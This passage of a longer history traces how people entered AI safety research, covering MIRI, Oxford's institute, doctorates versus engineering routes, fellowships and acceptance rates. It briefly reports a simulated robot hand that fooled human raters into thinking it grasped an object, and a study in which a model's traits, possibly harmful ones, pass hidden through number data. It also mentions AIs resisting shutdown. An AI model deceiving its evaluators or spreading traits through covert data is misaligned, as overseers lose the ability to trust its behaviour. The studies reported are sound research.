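Soares himself was much faster. He had a bachelor's degree in computer science and economics and was working as a software engineer at Google when he started on Helm's books in 2013. After about five months, he attended a MIRI workshop in December, contributed to the research there, and became a research associate. MIRI hired him in 2014, and a year later he was running it. He published reviews of the books, and his website, which includes *On saving the world*, collects his advice on studying alone.

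His case is good evidence that MIRI didn't insist on a doctorate. It is weaker evidence about people with no degree, since his job and studies had already taught him to program and to think fairly mathematically. Of the others who joined the research team in 2014 and 2015, Taylor had no doctorate either, while Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch had doctorates in mathematics.

### What Yudkowsky thought he had missed

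Yudkowsky had no degree, and he was open about how this had limited him. In 2011 he told the mathematician John Baez that he had been a "spoiled math prodigy". He was very good for his age, so he got by on results he could see intuitively and never trained against other talented children. He said that he knew practically no advanced mathematics by a real mathematician's standard.

Yudkowsky compared himself with Marcello Herreshoff, a Stanford student who had trained for competitions and worked with him in the summers. Herreshoff once proved in 30 seconds something that Yudkowsky had failed to prove in an hour. But when Herreshoff finished a long derivation, Yudkowsky would sometimes look at the last line and say it was wrong, and he was right about half the time.

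Yudkowsky guessed that 95% of the difficulty in his research lay in working out which theorem was true and worth proving, and the rest in proving it. He still thought he might need to get better at proving theorems to know which ones to aim for.

He later published mathematical work with Herreshoff and others, so a self-taught person could contribute at this level. But he had helped found the institute and never had to persuade a stranger to hire him. He could also check his ideas with trained mathematicians, which someone working alone with a reading list could not do.

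### The university alternative at Oxford

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. It studied many of the same questions as MIRI, as well as other existential risks. Soares's guide includes papers by its staff on corrigibility and on how to combine conflicting moral views.

The institute's recruits had far more conventional credentials. It was part of Oxford and hired through the university's procedures, and research posts there normally go to people who have a doctorate or have nearly finished one. Anders Sandberg's was in computational neuroscience, Stuart Armstrong's in mathematics and Toby Ord's in philosophy. Bostrom cared less about discipline than a normal department would, and looked for people who could work on large, ill-defined questions that belonged to no single subject. There were exceptions to the rule about doctorates, such as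 Daniel Dewey, who came from a software job at Google to work on machine superintelligence.

Unlike a job at MIRI, which was outside academia, an Oxford post gave a researcher a title that journalists, officials and other academics recognised. But it also meant that the Future of Humanity Institute depended on the university. The Faculty of Philosophy stopped the institute from hiring and raising money in 2020, and it closed in April 2024.

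### Workshops with CFAR

From late 2012, MIRI held research workshops where a small group of mathematicians worked on its open problems for several days. The November 2012 workshop led to Christiano's work on how a logical system could assign probabilities to statements about itself.

These suited people who could already do the research. In 2015, MIRI and CFAR, the rationality training organisation, started the MIRI Summer Fellows Program for those who were nearly ready. By its fifth year it was a two-week retreat in Bodega Bay, California, for mathematicians, computer scientists and programmers. Participants took CFAR's classes on reasoning, learned how MIRI saw the field and where its leading researchers disagreed, then spent several days on open problems with MIRI's staff. Food and lodging were free, but participants could not commute or keep up a job during the two weeks. The application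 process, with a deadline followed by interviews, was much more formal than in 2009, when people emailed Anna Salamon.

The two organisations later added AI Risk for Computer Scientists, a five-day workshop that ran about every two months and put less weight on mathematics. People with jobs could attend more easily because five days fits into a normal holiday. The workshops also let MIRI meet people whose CVs would not have stood out, though the format favoured those who made a good impression quickly.

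### Was MIRI reaching the right people?

In October 2013 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of GiveWell, which advises donors, met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser together with two Stanford researchers, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. Karnofsky was not sure that MIRI was appealing to the right people. Early in the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, he asks whether its strategy is "targeting the right group of people". He went on to lead Open Philanthropy, which later became one of MIRI's largest funders.

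Muehlhauser answered that technical problems attracted smarter people than strategy did, and that he wanted the smartest people in the world thinking about both. He added that other groups, including the one at Oxford, were now doing the strategy research. Steinhardt, a doctoral student in computer science, thought this was oversimplified. He argued that intelligence isn't a single quantity that a project can use for anything, and that mathematicians might not have the best skills for this problem. He expected human-level AI to come from statistical methods, which learn from data, and doubted that approaches based on logic would ever scale that far.

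They also disagreed about whether academics could do the work. MIRI (2014) published a summary in which Yudkowsky complains that newcomers to the subject never seem to ask what could go wrong with their bright ideas. Steinhardt and Karnofsky thought this failure was irrelevant to academics' ability to do the work, because it doesn't happen in better-developed fields. Karnofsky believed academics mainly lacked a willingness to choose their topic by its importance.

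Steinhardt and Amodei thought MIRI could just describe its problems in English, since academics know how to formalise a problem once they understand it. Yudkowsky said he treasured such miracles but did not rely on them. He thought MIRI had to get a problem 50% or 80% of the way to a solution before handing it to anyone else.

Steinhardt was largely right about the technology. The most capable AI systems of the following decade learned from data, and the demand for people who could experiment on them soon overtook the demand for logicians. The dispute about academics is harder to settle. Many took up AI safety after 2015, as Karnofsky and Amodei had expected, but they mostly chose problems closer to existing machine learning than MIRI's were.

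### What became of the route

MIRI began to move away from pure mathematics in 2016, when it added a research agenda on machine learning. In March 2019 it added a recommendation to the top of Soares's guide that people with a background in computer science or software apply to its workshops and to work there as engineers. Applicants didn't need to know anything about MIRI's research first. By June 2022 MIRI was hiring less and had stopped running the workshops for computer scientists, and it referred newcomers to Redwood Research and to guides for independent researchers.

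Two years later MIRI turned mainly to policy and public communication. One reader of Bourgon's *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* welcomed the change but wondered whether staff recruited for their technical knowledge could adapt to work that needed quite different skills. The question was fair, because MIRI had once made mathematical talent its first requirement.

Mathematicians are still being invited into AI safety research. In *Math for AI Safety*, published in September, Levine (2026) offers them open problems in four areas and says they need no experience in AI safety. The question in the algebra section is what a concept learned by an AI is in mathematical terms. In the section on analysis and geometry, it is which of the many algorithms that fit the training data an AI ends up with.

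The logic section starts from a theorem from MIRI's research. Two programs that can read each other's code play a game in which each does better by betraying the other, although both would be better off if they cooperated. A program called FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Two FairBots would seem to be stuck, because each must first prove that the other will cooperate.

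Löb's theorem shows that the two FairBots do cooperate. If a formal system strong enough for arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then by the theorem it can also prove P. Let P be "both FairBots cooperate". If there were a proof of P, each FairBot would find it and cooperate, which would make P true. The system can prove this implication, so it can prove P, and both programs cooperate.

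The theorem assumes unlimited time to search for proofs, which no real program has, so Levine asks how much longer the proof of P can be than the proof of the if-statement. As a first step, he suggests programming two simple agents and recording the smallest limit on proof length at which they cooperate. Another problem concerns an agent that chooses between two medical treatments. An observer can calculate what the agent believes about the treatments by changing the odds that each will work and watching when the agent switches. Levine asks how many experiments this takes when each reveals only one choice.

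Levine writes for working mathematicians, but a self-taught programmer could attempt some of the first steps. He invites readers to send solutions and corrections to a public collection of problems. This resembles the second of Soares's two paths, in which an outsider solved a problem and posted the answer, but Levine has no job to offer people who do this.

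## Machine-learning engineers and the question of the doctorate, 2016 to 2023

In 2016 Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, who had argued with MIRI about its strategy three years earlier, published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" with four co-authors. The paper described safety as a set of problems in machine learning. In machine learning a program, usually a neural network with a very large number of adjustable values, learns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. One of the paper's examples was a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.

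Researchers could study such problems by training a neural network and watching what it did. A mathematician can work on a theorem alone, but these experiments needed people who could build a network, run it on expensive computers and find out why it wasn't learning. OpenAI and DeepMind had the computers and the money, and they began to hire such people.

### Teaching a robot to do a backflip

Daniel Ziegler, an engineer on OpenAI's safety team, explained an early experiment of this kind in *PhD or programming?* by Wiblin and Harris (2018), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. The experiment used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, receives a number called a reward, and learns to do whatever earns more of it. In a video game the reward can simply be the score. A backflip has no score, and it is surprisingly hard to write a formula for a good one, so the researchers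 had people teach the program what to aim for:

1. A simulated robot, little more than one hopping leg, moves about at random while the program saves short clips.
2. A person watches two clips side by side and picks the one that looks more like a backflip.
3. A neural network learns to predict these choices by giving each clip a total reward.
4. The robot trains to earn as much of this predicted reward as it can.
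5. The person compares new clips from the improved robot, and the cycle repeats.

According to Ziegler, a few hundred comparisons worked much better than a formula written by hand.

Most of the hours go into engineering. Somebody has to connect the simulator to the two learning programs, build a website where people can compare clips, and make everything run fast enough to be practical. Debugging is harder than in ordinary software because a learning program with a mistake often doesn't crash. The robot just learns badly, and the cause could be a wrong sign in one line, a poorly chosen setting or a bad idea.

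The third step uses statistics. If the network gives clip A a total reward of *a* and clip B a total of *b*, it predicts that the person will choose A with probability e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*). Equal totals give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people really made as likely as possible, so one careless click has little effect. Statistics is useful again at the end, because training begins from random values and two runs of the same code can turn out very differently, so one good backflip may be luck.

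Before any of this, researchers need judgement to choose the task. People can recognise a good backflip at a glance but can't easily write down what makes it good, so it is a useful test of learning from human feedback. Running forwards would have shown little, because the researchers could simply have rewarded distance. They also needed judgement to read the results. In a related test, a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object, so that the person watching thought it had grasped the object. The predicted reward was high, and only someone who asked what the robot was really doing would have noticed the problem.

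### From a doctorate first to applying "right now"

80,000 Hours at first gave would-be safety researchers fairly conventional advice. In its early review of the career, it described a machine-learning doctorate at a good university as the usual first step, although it already said that engineers could take a master's degree or train in industry instead. It also published a reading list on AI safety in August 2016 and a review of machine-learning doctorates in June 2017.

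In March 2018 Jan Leike explained on the 80,000 Hours podcast how to join him as a Research Scientist at DeepMind. 80,000 Hours summarised his steps as taking a degree in computer science and mathematics, choosing the harder courses, publishing at least one paper, and then doing a doctorate with a supervisor who has plenty of time. Eight months later it released its interview with Ziegler and Catherine Olsson, who had both left doctorates, together with Olsson's written guide to becoming an engineer in the field.

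The next full review, from about 2023, said that strong software engineers could apply for research contributor jobs "right now", even without a background in machine learning. Its Effective Altruism Forum edition, *AI safety technical research career review*, described two other starting points. It said that people who could get into a top-ten machine-learning doctorate were on track to become research leads, and that people with very strong mathematics or theoretical computer science would probably suit theoretical work.

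80,000 Hours kept the doctorate as one route into the field and added a second for people who could already program well. It also warned that jobs were hard to get, partly because of a shortage of managers. An engineer could be good enough for the work and still not find a team with anyone free to supervise them.

### Two people who left their doctorates

Ziegler had studied computer science at MIT, where he helped prove mathematically that a file system would never lose data. Stanford accepted him for a doctorate in machine learning although he had almost no experience in the subject. He went on leave after two weeks. He had a lot of catching up to do and no research idea of his own that he thought would make much difference, and an online analysis of his DNA had just wrongly suggested that he had a rare heart condition.

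After a few months off, Ziegler applied to OpenAI and MIRI as an engineer, and spent six weeks preparing for the OpenAI interview. Josh Achiam of OpenAI's safety team had a list of about fifty important papers on deep reinforcement learning. Ziegler and a housemate read one or two of them a day and picked a handful to reimplement from scratch. Some days he coded for 12 hours, trying to get the programs to work. Both organisations offered him a job, and he chose OpenAI.

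Wiblin and Harris contrast Ziegler's six weeks with the six years that a doctorate might have taken. The comparison makes the shorter route look slightly better than it was, because Ziegler already had an MIT degree, research experience and years of programming, and had hoped to do useful safety research during the doctorate. He was already a very good computer scientist, and in six weeks he learned enough machine learning to pass an interview in the field.

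Olsson studied computer science and brain science at MIT, then spent three years on a doctorate in computational neuroscience at New York University. She had a good laboratory and a good project, and for a long time she didn't know why she was unhappy. She later decided that the work was too solitary, that the results came too slowly, and that she wasn't trying to change anything in particular in the world. She left with a master's degree, expecting to do data science for a company she didn't care about.

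Before settling for that, she wrote to Greg Brockman, a founder of OpenAI whom she had known slightly at MIT, to ask whether he had any jobs. OpenAI was hiring software engineers, and she worked there before moving to Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups. At Google Brain she worked on adversarial examples, which are inputs, such as images, with tiny changes that make a network misidentify them.

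Olsson and Ziegler both thought others could copy them, and both advised people to start doing the work they wanted to be paid for. Olsson suggested small steps, such as taking a statistics class or doing some data analysis in one's current job, while Ziegler preferred to start with a hard project and learn the missing mathematics along the way. Ziegler's method is quicker, but it is easier for people who have savings and no other job. Olsson's message to Brockman is harder to copy, because most people do not know anyone who runs an AI company.

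Olsson also pointed out that only some safety problems were ready for engineers. Work on adversarial examples had agreed questions and tools, so a competent programmer who could read the papers could contribute quickly. Other questions were so vague that adding programmers wouldn't help. Ziegler thought an engineer could rely partly on other people's judgement here. He had compared the existing research programmes and joined the one he found most promising, without having to devise one himself.

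### Which jobs required a doctorate in 2022

It became standard to divide the jobs into research leads, who invented a research programme, and research contributors, who joined one. *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (Rogers-Smith, 2022) took this division from a list of career questions and answers by Rohin Shah of DeepMind. The two roles were never fully separate, since each needed some of the other's skill.

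DeepMind required a doctorate for the post of Research Scientist but not for that of Research Engineer. Scientists were expected to lead projects. Engineers were not, but they could lead one if they persuaded their manager and colleagues that it was worthwhile. OpenAI and Anthropic gave both scientists and engineers the title "Member of Technical Staff" and did not formally require a doctorate, though most people who led projects there had one.

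In April 2022 Rogers-Smith, or more probably Shah, who wrote almost all of this part of the guide, could name ten research leads without doctorates who seemed clearly worth funding. 80,000 Hours estimated that about 300 people worked in the whole technical field that year, so ten is more than a couple of exceptions. But the list is one person's, and there is no count of leads with doctorates to compare it with. According to the guide, several of the ten might also do much better work five years later if they took a doctorate then.

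For contributors, the organisations described practical tests instead of qualifications. Rogers-Smith collected several:

- DeepMind would probably want to interview someone who could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours and shared its interests.
- Andy Jones of Anthropic asked whether a person could, with a few weeks' work, add a feature to a major machine-learning library or fix a serious bug in it.
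- A member of staff at Redwood Research thought that anyone able to program a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, should already be talking to Redwood.

Jones's test describes people whom Anthropic would have hired at once and expected to be useful in their first week. Rogers-Smith warned readers not to treat it as a test of whether they could ever become such people. The warning matters for people teaching themselves at home, who could easily fail the test and give up. The view at Anthropic was that long coding experience is the hard part and that the company could teach the machine learning.

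DeepMind's few hundred hours are close to what Ziegler did, since six weeks at 50 or 60 hours a week comes to between 300 and 360. Someone with a full-time job and 15 free hours a week would need about five months for the same amount. Rogers-Smith suggested starting with a small language model built from existing parts, and only later writing a transformer oneself. He advised people to send a laboratory their plan before they began, and to publish the code afterwards so that an employer could inspect it. (AI systems can now write much of this code, so a finished replication probably proves less about its author than it did in 2022.)

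Contributor jobs in theory were much rarer. In May 2022 the only place Rogers-Smith knew of that offered them was the Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit led by Paul Christiano. A year later, 80,000 Hours reported that the center was willing to hire people with no research background. It looked for people who had original ideas about open problems, experience designing algorithms or proving theorems, and broad mathematical knowledge, and who had already thought a lot about alignment.

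All these rules and tests date from 2022 and 2023. Companies often rewrite their job advertisements, so anyone applying in 2026 should check the current ones before deciding whether to get a doctorate.

### Chris Olah, who has no degree

Chris Olah was a first-year university student in Canada when the police arrested a member of his community workshop after mistaking a hobby chemistry set for a bomb factory. Olah attended the bail hearings and took notes for the defence. The next year he took time off to attend the whole trial, which ended in an acquittal, and he never went back to finish his degree.

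In 2012 Chris Olah won a Thiel Fellowship of $100,000 over two years, which pays people under 20 to work on ambitious projects instead of studying. In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, he says a third party's approval was probably worth more than the money. The adults in his life had opposed his plans but accepted them once he had funding.

He then spent four years at Google Brain, where he developed methods for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. He also co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". He later led OpenAI's interpretability team, then left with several colleagues to help found Anthropic. He is a research lead, and people in the field who argue that a doctorate is unnecessary usually mention him.

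Olah says he got his start by combining art and machine learning. He was exceptional at neither, but he thinks that for a while he may have been the best person in the world at the two combined. His illustrated explanations of difficult ideas made him known. He recommends looking for useful combinations of skills that universities don't already teach, because they attract less competition. But most combinations are useless, and picking a good one takes judgement.

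He also put a great deal of work into emails, sometimes spending a week on one. He considers 99% of the messages he gets from strangers terrible. He recommends finding a researcher who is not too famous, reading their papers properly and asking questions that show it. This takes only time, and an outsider with no degree can do it as well as anybody.

Yet when people write to ask Olah whether they should go to university, he tells almost all of them to go. He says working alone takes more self-discipline than most people have. The people he saw do well on the fellowship had either finished a degree before they were 20 or completed a large project of their own in software or science. He suggests a demanding test based on this. Someone who has already done a big project without being made to, and who can afford to live in the meantime, has a reasonable chance. Olah himself also had a fallback,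 since he could have returned to university after the two years.

### For and against a doctorate

The main argument for a doctorate is that research leads need to learn how to choose a problem, plan the work and finish it, and a doctorate gives them several years of practice. Olah calls skill at choosing problems "taste" and skill at carrying out the work "technique". Taste is slow to develop because a researcher may need a year to discover that a project was a bad idea. A good supervisor speeds this up by telling the student in advance.

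Olah thinks a mentor outside a university can do this too. A beginner can list problems that seem important, ask an experienced researcher to score each from one to ten, and discuss the disagreements. He also recommends learning technique by programming alongside someone better. Both methods need access to a skilled researcher, which doctoral students are supposed to get and self-taught people usually lack. Rogers-Smith also considered mentorship from a great researcher the most important thing for a future lead, wherever it happened.

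A doctorate also gave access to jobs such as Research Scientist at DeepMind, and academic careers require one. Doctoral students have more freedom than most employees, and some do valuable safety research before they graduate.

But a doctorate takes four to six years, and the student may spend them on a subject unrelated to safety. Much depends on the supervisor, whom applicants can't judge well in advance. Many students find the work isolating, and Rogers-Smith advised people with depression, anxiety or attention problems to be especially careful, though he didn't rule out a doctorate for them. He also thought universities were a poor place to learn engineering, because few academics are excellent engineers or have a reason to train one. Doctoral students are also paid much less than engineers, whom he expected in 2022 to earn more than $100,000 a year.

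People who disagree about doctorates often disagree about when AI will match human abilities across the board. If a new student graduates in five years, they would have about ten years to use the training if AI reaches that level in 15 years, but almost none if it does so in five. 80,000 Hours thought these timelines should matter less than how well a particular doctorate suits a particular person. It argued that people spend the first years of any career mostly learning, that doctoral students can do useful work, and that they can drop out if such AI arrives sooner than they expected.

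Starting a doctorate doesn't commit anyone to finishing it, and Olsson and Ziegler didn't finish theirs. But dropping out can be slow. Stanford let Ziegler take leave after two weeks, while Olsson stayed an extra year, partly because New York University was stricter. A student who began a five-year doctorate in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, will graduate in 2027, so waiting probably had a greater downside than 80,000 Hours assumed in 2023.

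Olsson compared a doctorate to a workshop full of tools, which is very useful to someone who arrives with a project but frustrating to someone who starts plugging things together without one. She suggested that people first work somewhere else, ideally in a job with some unstructured time, to find out how they behave when nobody sets their tasks. In 2023 a doctorate still looked like the better choice for someone who wanted to lead research, had a topic in mind and had found a good supervisor who worked on it, but a strong programmer who wanted to run experiments gained little from one.

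### Do machine-learning experts know about AI safety?

Training in machine learning may not include much about safety. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts how well they knew eight concepts, four from machine learning and four from AI safety. The table gives the share who had never heard of a concept or had only heard of it.

| Concept | Meaning | Unfamiliar |
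|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning algorithms | methods by which programs learn from data | 0% |
| Logistic regression | a simple method for predicting yes or no | 2% |
| Markov random fields | a way to represent which variables depend directly on which | 41% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training data | 43% |
| The alignment problem | making AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
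| Scalable oversight | supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | the tendency of agents with different goals to share sub-goals, such as staying switched on | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | the idea that AI should do what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% |

Field writes in the abstract that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. More had therefore heard of it than the abstract reports. Even so, most of them could not have explained why a safety researcher might worry about an AI resisting shutdown.

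The survey compares these experts with safety specialists, who made up only 9.3% of respondents, or ten people at most. The published percentages yield whole numbers of people only if 86 respondents stated their occupation, which would make eight safety specialists. Most of the specialists came from one fellowship in Cambridge. They knew the safety concepts better than the experts and machine learning slightly worse, but with so few people, a different group could easily have given another result.

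Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% replied. People already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply, which would make the real gap in knowledge wider than the survey measured. Respondents also rated their own familiarity, and the survey had no questions to check their ratings.

There is little evidence for Field's suggestion that some experts dismiss the dangers because they haven't read the research. People who knew instrumental convergence better were a little less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. People may also read more about safety because they are already worried. When Field gave respondents a short article to read, in some cases by a writer alarmed about AI, their opinions barely changed.

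Going by the survey, a company that hired a machine-learning expert in 2025 could not assume that the person knew what scalable oversight was. It could probably teach them in a few weeks, though, far less time than it takes to become good at machine learning. Not every gap matters, since an engineer can work on interpretability for years without needing Yudkowsky's 2004 idea of coherent extrapolated volition.

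### Eleven researchers and how they learned

The podcast with Olsson and Ziegler inspired *How to become an AI safety researcher*, a set of interviews done for the non-profit Nonlinear in about 2022. The interviewer wanted a larger sample and talked to eleven people, one of whom, Vael Gates, preferred not to be called a safety researcher. All had studied science, technology or mathematics at university, most often computer science or mathematics. Three had left doctorates, and almost all the others had finished one or were still working on one.

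Some researchers took indirect routes into AI safety. John Wentworth spent five years as a data scientist, became interested in the nature of agents, attended MIRI's summer programme and then got a grant for independent research. William Saunders learned machine learning at Google, started a doctorate but left before writing a thesis, and eventually joined OpenAI's alignment team. Ramana Kumar was doing a doctorate on computer-checked proofs when he went to a MIRI workshop. He began joint research and later got a job at DeepMind through people he met there.

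Alex Turner was already doing a doctorate in AI when he read Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and decided to work on safety. He studied the mathematics in MIRI's research guide on his own, got to know people in the field and won an internship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI. He then changed his topic and his supervisor. A doctoral student can therefore switch to safety from an unrelated subject, but this means starting again halfway through.

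The technical skills they named were linear algebra, probability, calculus, programming, and training and debugging neural networks. Those who worked with language models also found web development useful, because they had to collect judgements from people, as in the backflip experiment. Kumar, who did more theoretical work, also recommended some economics, psychology and philosophy.

They named just as many skills that have little to do with code:

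- research taste, which most people developed by working with an experienced researcher and trying to absorb how they think;
- reading, with many of the eleven recommending at least one paper a day and notes on anything worth remembering;
- clear writing, because colleagues ignore work that they can't follow and employers can't judge a project that nobody wrote up;
- patience with a field that has few settled methods, including the habit of stopping to ask whether a satisfying piece of mathematics still has anything to do with the problem;
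- enough confidence to pursue an idea without waiting for permission;
- turning a vague intuition into mathematics or code that can prove it wrong.

The interviewer thought that studying mathematics helps with the last of these. A reader objected that mathematics students mostly derive conclusions from definitions they are given, whereas safety researchers have to find the right definition for something messy in the world. MIRI had encountered the same difficulty when it recruited people who were good at proofs.

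Other readers added figures from employers, which made doctorates look less common than the interviews had. Of 24 technical staff at Anthropic in an early count, 12 had doctorates, nine of them in physics and none in machine learning. One of the other 12 had a GED, a high-school equivalency certificate. One of eight research staff at Redwood Research had started a doctorate, as had five of 11 at MIRI and one of two at the Alignment Research Center. These are small organisations, and the person who compiled the last three figures warned that they might be unusually low.

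All eleven interviewees had got into the field or close to it, which limits what anyone can learn from them. Many recommended reading a paper a day. To find out whether this helps, the interviewer would also have needed to talk to people who read a paper a day for two years and never got a job. If there are hundreds of them, the habit may be necessary but it isn't enough. The same limit applies to Olsson, Ziegler and Olah, whom 80,000 Hours invited onto its podcast because things had gone well for them.

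Successful people may not know which part of their past mattered. One reader of the interviews, a chief technology officer for hire, was often asked how he had got there. He had done a lot of programming for embedded systems, a route he would not recommend to anyone. Similarly, nearly all of the eleven interviewees had started a doctorate, but they entered the field when it offered few other places to learn research. All of them had also been to university, so the interviews provide no evidence about the chances of people who had not.

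## Courses, fellowships and grants in place of a degree, 2021 to 2026

From 2021, newcomers had more places outside universities to learn research. That year Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, wrote a reading list that volunteers in Cambridge turned into a course. Early in 2022, Redwood Research ran a machine-learning bootcamp for people who wanted to work on alignment. MATS opened applications to everyone that summer and accepted a third of applicants.

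By 2026 a newcomer could take a reading course, attend a bootcamp, do a project in public, win a place on a mentored fellowship, and then apply for a job or a grant. The best-known of these programmes don't formally require a degree. People often skip or repeat steps, and far more start than finish.

### From a reading course to a first post

BlueDot Impact, a non-profit, runs the best-known introductory courses. They are free and usually take a few hours a week for five or six weeks. Participants read papers and essays each week and discuss them online in small groups. They learn the vocabulary, the main arguments about risk and roughly who works on what. In November 2026 cleverhack listed two courses open for applications, one on the strategic questions that advanced AI raises and one on governing it.

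Finishing a course shows employers only that someone is interested. By 2025 BlueDot had taught more than 4,000 people, nearly four times the number working in the field according to the 2025 count, so most of its students can't have found jobs there.

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a technical bootcamp that teaches engineers in London for four to five weeks. It pays for travel, visas, accommodation and meals, so participants mainly give up a month of work. Applicants need to know Python and basic linear algebra, calculus and probability.

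Students start the curriculum by building a small network that recognises images and writing the code that adjusts it after each mistake. Then they program a transformer and look inside a trained one to find which parts produce a particular behaviour. The reinforcement learning chapter goes from simple games to training a language model on human preferences, using the same statistics as the backflip experiment. Another chapter covers evaluations, which are tests of whether a model can do something dangerous or tends to do it. Students mostly program in pairs and finish with a project of their own.

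ARENA publishes all of this material, so anyone who doesn't get a place can do the exercises at home. Five weeks at 40 hours a week is 200 hours, which would take a little over three months at 15 hours a week. Working alone is probably slower, because there is nobody nearby to help find bugs.

Being able to program a transformer was enough to interest Redwood in 2022, but an employer in 2026 would probably want more, since the solutions to the exercises are online. A public project is better evidence because the newcomer has to choose the question. They might test a published method for detecting when a model is lying on a model the original researchers didn't use, then write up the results, including any failures. Small experiments like this often need less than $100 of rented computing and a month or two of evenings.

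People can do such a project through an organised programme. Apart Research runs weekend hackathons, and AI Safety Camp puts people into teams. In its advice to applicants, MATS also suggests SPAR, a part-time mentored programme. MATS counts blog posts and open-source projects as evidence of skill, as well as formal publications.

Mentored fellowships are the first paid step. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, fellows talk to their mentor for at least an hour a week, and most also meet weekly with a research manager. They usually hand in a research plan halfway through and present their results at the end. LASR Labs in London puts fellows into small teams for 13 weeks and pays £15,000. The ERA fellowship in Cambridge lasts ten weeks and covers both safety and governance.

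Fellows can do good research. In one project Anthropic describes, fellows took a "teacher" model with a preference for owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They then trained a second model on those numbers, and it acquired the preference, although the numbers had nothing to do with owls. This happened only when both models came from the same base model. Harmful traits could spread the same way, even if the data is carefully filtered.

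After a fellowship, a researcher can tell employers what the applicant did and how much help they needed, which matters because employers have little time to supervise beginners. But one fellowship may not be enough. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that over 60% of scholars still considered their publication record an obstacle at the end of the programme, and that funding had become a bigger obstacle than at the start. According to *Applying to MATS*, about 75% of fellows continue into an extension of six to twelve months after the three-month programme, so most spend nine to fifteen months there in total.

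### What four programmes ask for

These are the conditions the main programmes stated in 2026.

| Programme | Length and pay | Formal credentials | What it wants | Place and permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 12 weeks, $1,600 a week plus housing | All backgrounds and levels of experience | Commitment to the mission, evidence of research or relevant skill, references | Berkeley or London; J-1 visa for the US, no visa help for London |
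| Astra | Five months, $8,400 a month | No earlier AI safety experience needed | Technical or specialist experience, references | Berkeley |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | Four months, $3,850 a week in the US | The degree rule for staff doesn't apply | Fluent Python, full-time availability | US, UK or Canada; existing right to work there |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Just under five months, monthly stipend | No specific academic credentials | Research ability, technical judgement, ability to carry out a project, letters of reference | Berkeley or remote |

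OpenAI's external AI safety research fellowship requires no particular academic credentials and is open to people from fields such as social science and cybersecurity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship*. Fellows must produce something substantial by the end, such as a paper or a dataset. They get credits for OpenAI's public models but no access to its internal systems.

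In a 2026 advertisement, Anthropic asks full-time staff for a bachelor's degree "or an equivalent combination of education, training, and/or experience", but says its staff policies don't apply to fellows. An older version exempted fellows only from the rules on visas and location. The University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* repeats Anthropic's statement that it funds technical talent "regardless of previous experience", but Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* says candidates must be fluent in Python, which a beginner can't achieve in a month.

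Constellation, the Berkeley non-profit that runs Astra, says that applicants need no earlier experience in AI safety, but it wants people who bring technical or specialist knowledge from another field. Astra's strategy and governance stream is for people who already know the subject of catastrophic risk well. A nurse who had spent ten years preparing hospitals for epidemics might qualify, but someone with no career yet probably wouldn't.

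MATS has the most open entry requirements on paper, since the only personal requirement it lists is that applicants be 18 by the time the programme starts. *MATS Winter 2027 applications are now open* says the programme looks for people whom traditional pipelines might overlook, including technical researchers with no experience of machine learning. However, MATS describes the people who get in as industry professionals, undergraduates with research potential, doctoral students and recent graduates, and people from policy. A self-taught programmer with a job would count as an industry professional. MATS also bans applicants from writing their applications with a language model, unless a particular form or test allows it.

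### Acceptance rates

MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. The 2025 figure includes everyone who submitted the first form. Among people who completed every stage, the acceptance rate was about 7%, so programmes with similar standards can publish quite different rates depending on which applicants they count.

The most detailed admissions record is MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, part of an unsigned analysis of its application data. In summer 2026, 2,203 people applied and 1,991 passed the first check. A language model then scored their materials, and 804 reached the mentors. The mentors ranked 189 of them, and 126 received offers, 5.7% of all applicants. The offer rate was 6.4% for people who chose the experimental research track and 2.2% for those who chose computing infrastructure, although applicants could choose several tracks.

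Other programmes appear to be harder to enter. A staff post, *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open*, gives acceptance rates of 1% to 5% for similar programmes and about 3% for Pivotal's own. cleverhack repeats second-hand estimates of about 1.6% for the Anthropic Fellows Program and closer to 20% for part-time remote programmes. A field-builder who surveyed fellowships in April 2026 found many rates below 3%, but had not yet published the data. Some programmes took fewer people than they had room for, so a low acceptance rate doesn't always mean a shortage of places.

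An applicant who sees "3%" may decide to try five programmes. The chance of five rejections would be 0.97 multiplied by itself five times:

1 − 0.97⁵ ≈ 1 − 0.86 = 0.14

That would give a 14% chance of at least one acceptance if the five decisions were independent. They aren't, because the programmes see more or less the same CV and references, so a rejection from one makes rejection by the others more likely.

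Suppose 10% of applicants are strong and have a 21% chance at each programme, while the rest have a 1% chance. The average is still 3%. A strong applicant who applies to all five programmes has a 69% chance of at least one offer, and a weak one has a 5% chance. The average across all applicants is about 11%, and nobody has the 14% chance that five independent 3% chances would give. Someone who doesn't know which group they belong to and has just had four rejections should expect about a 1.9% chance at the fifth programme.

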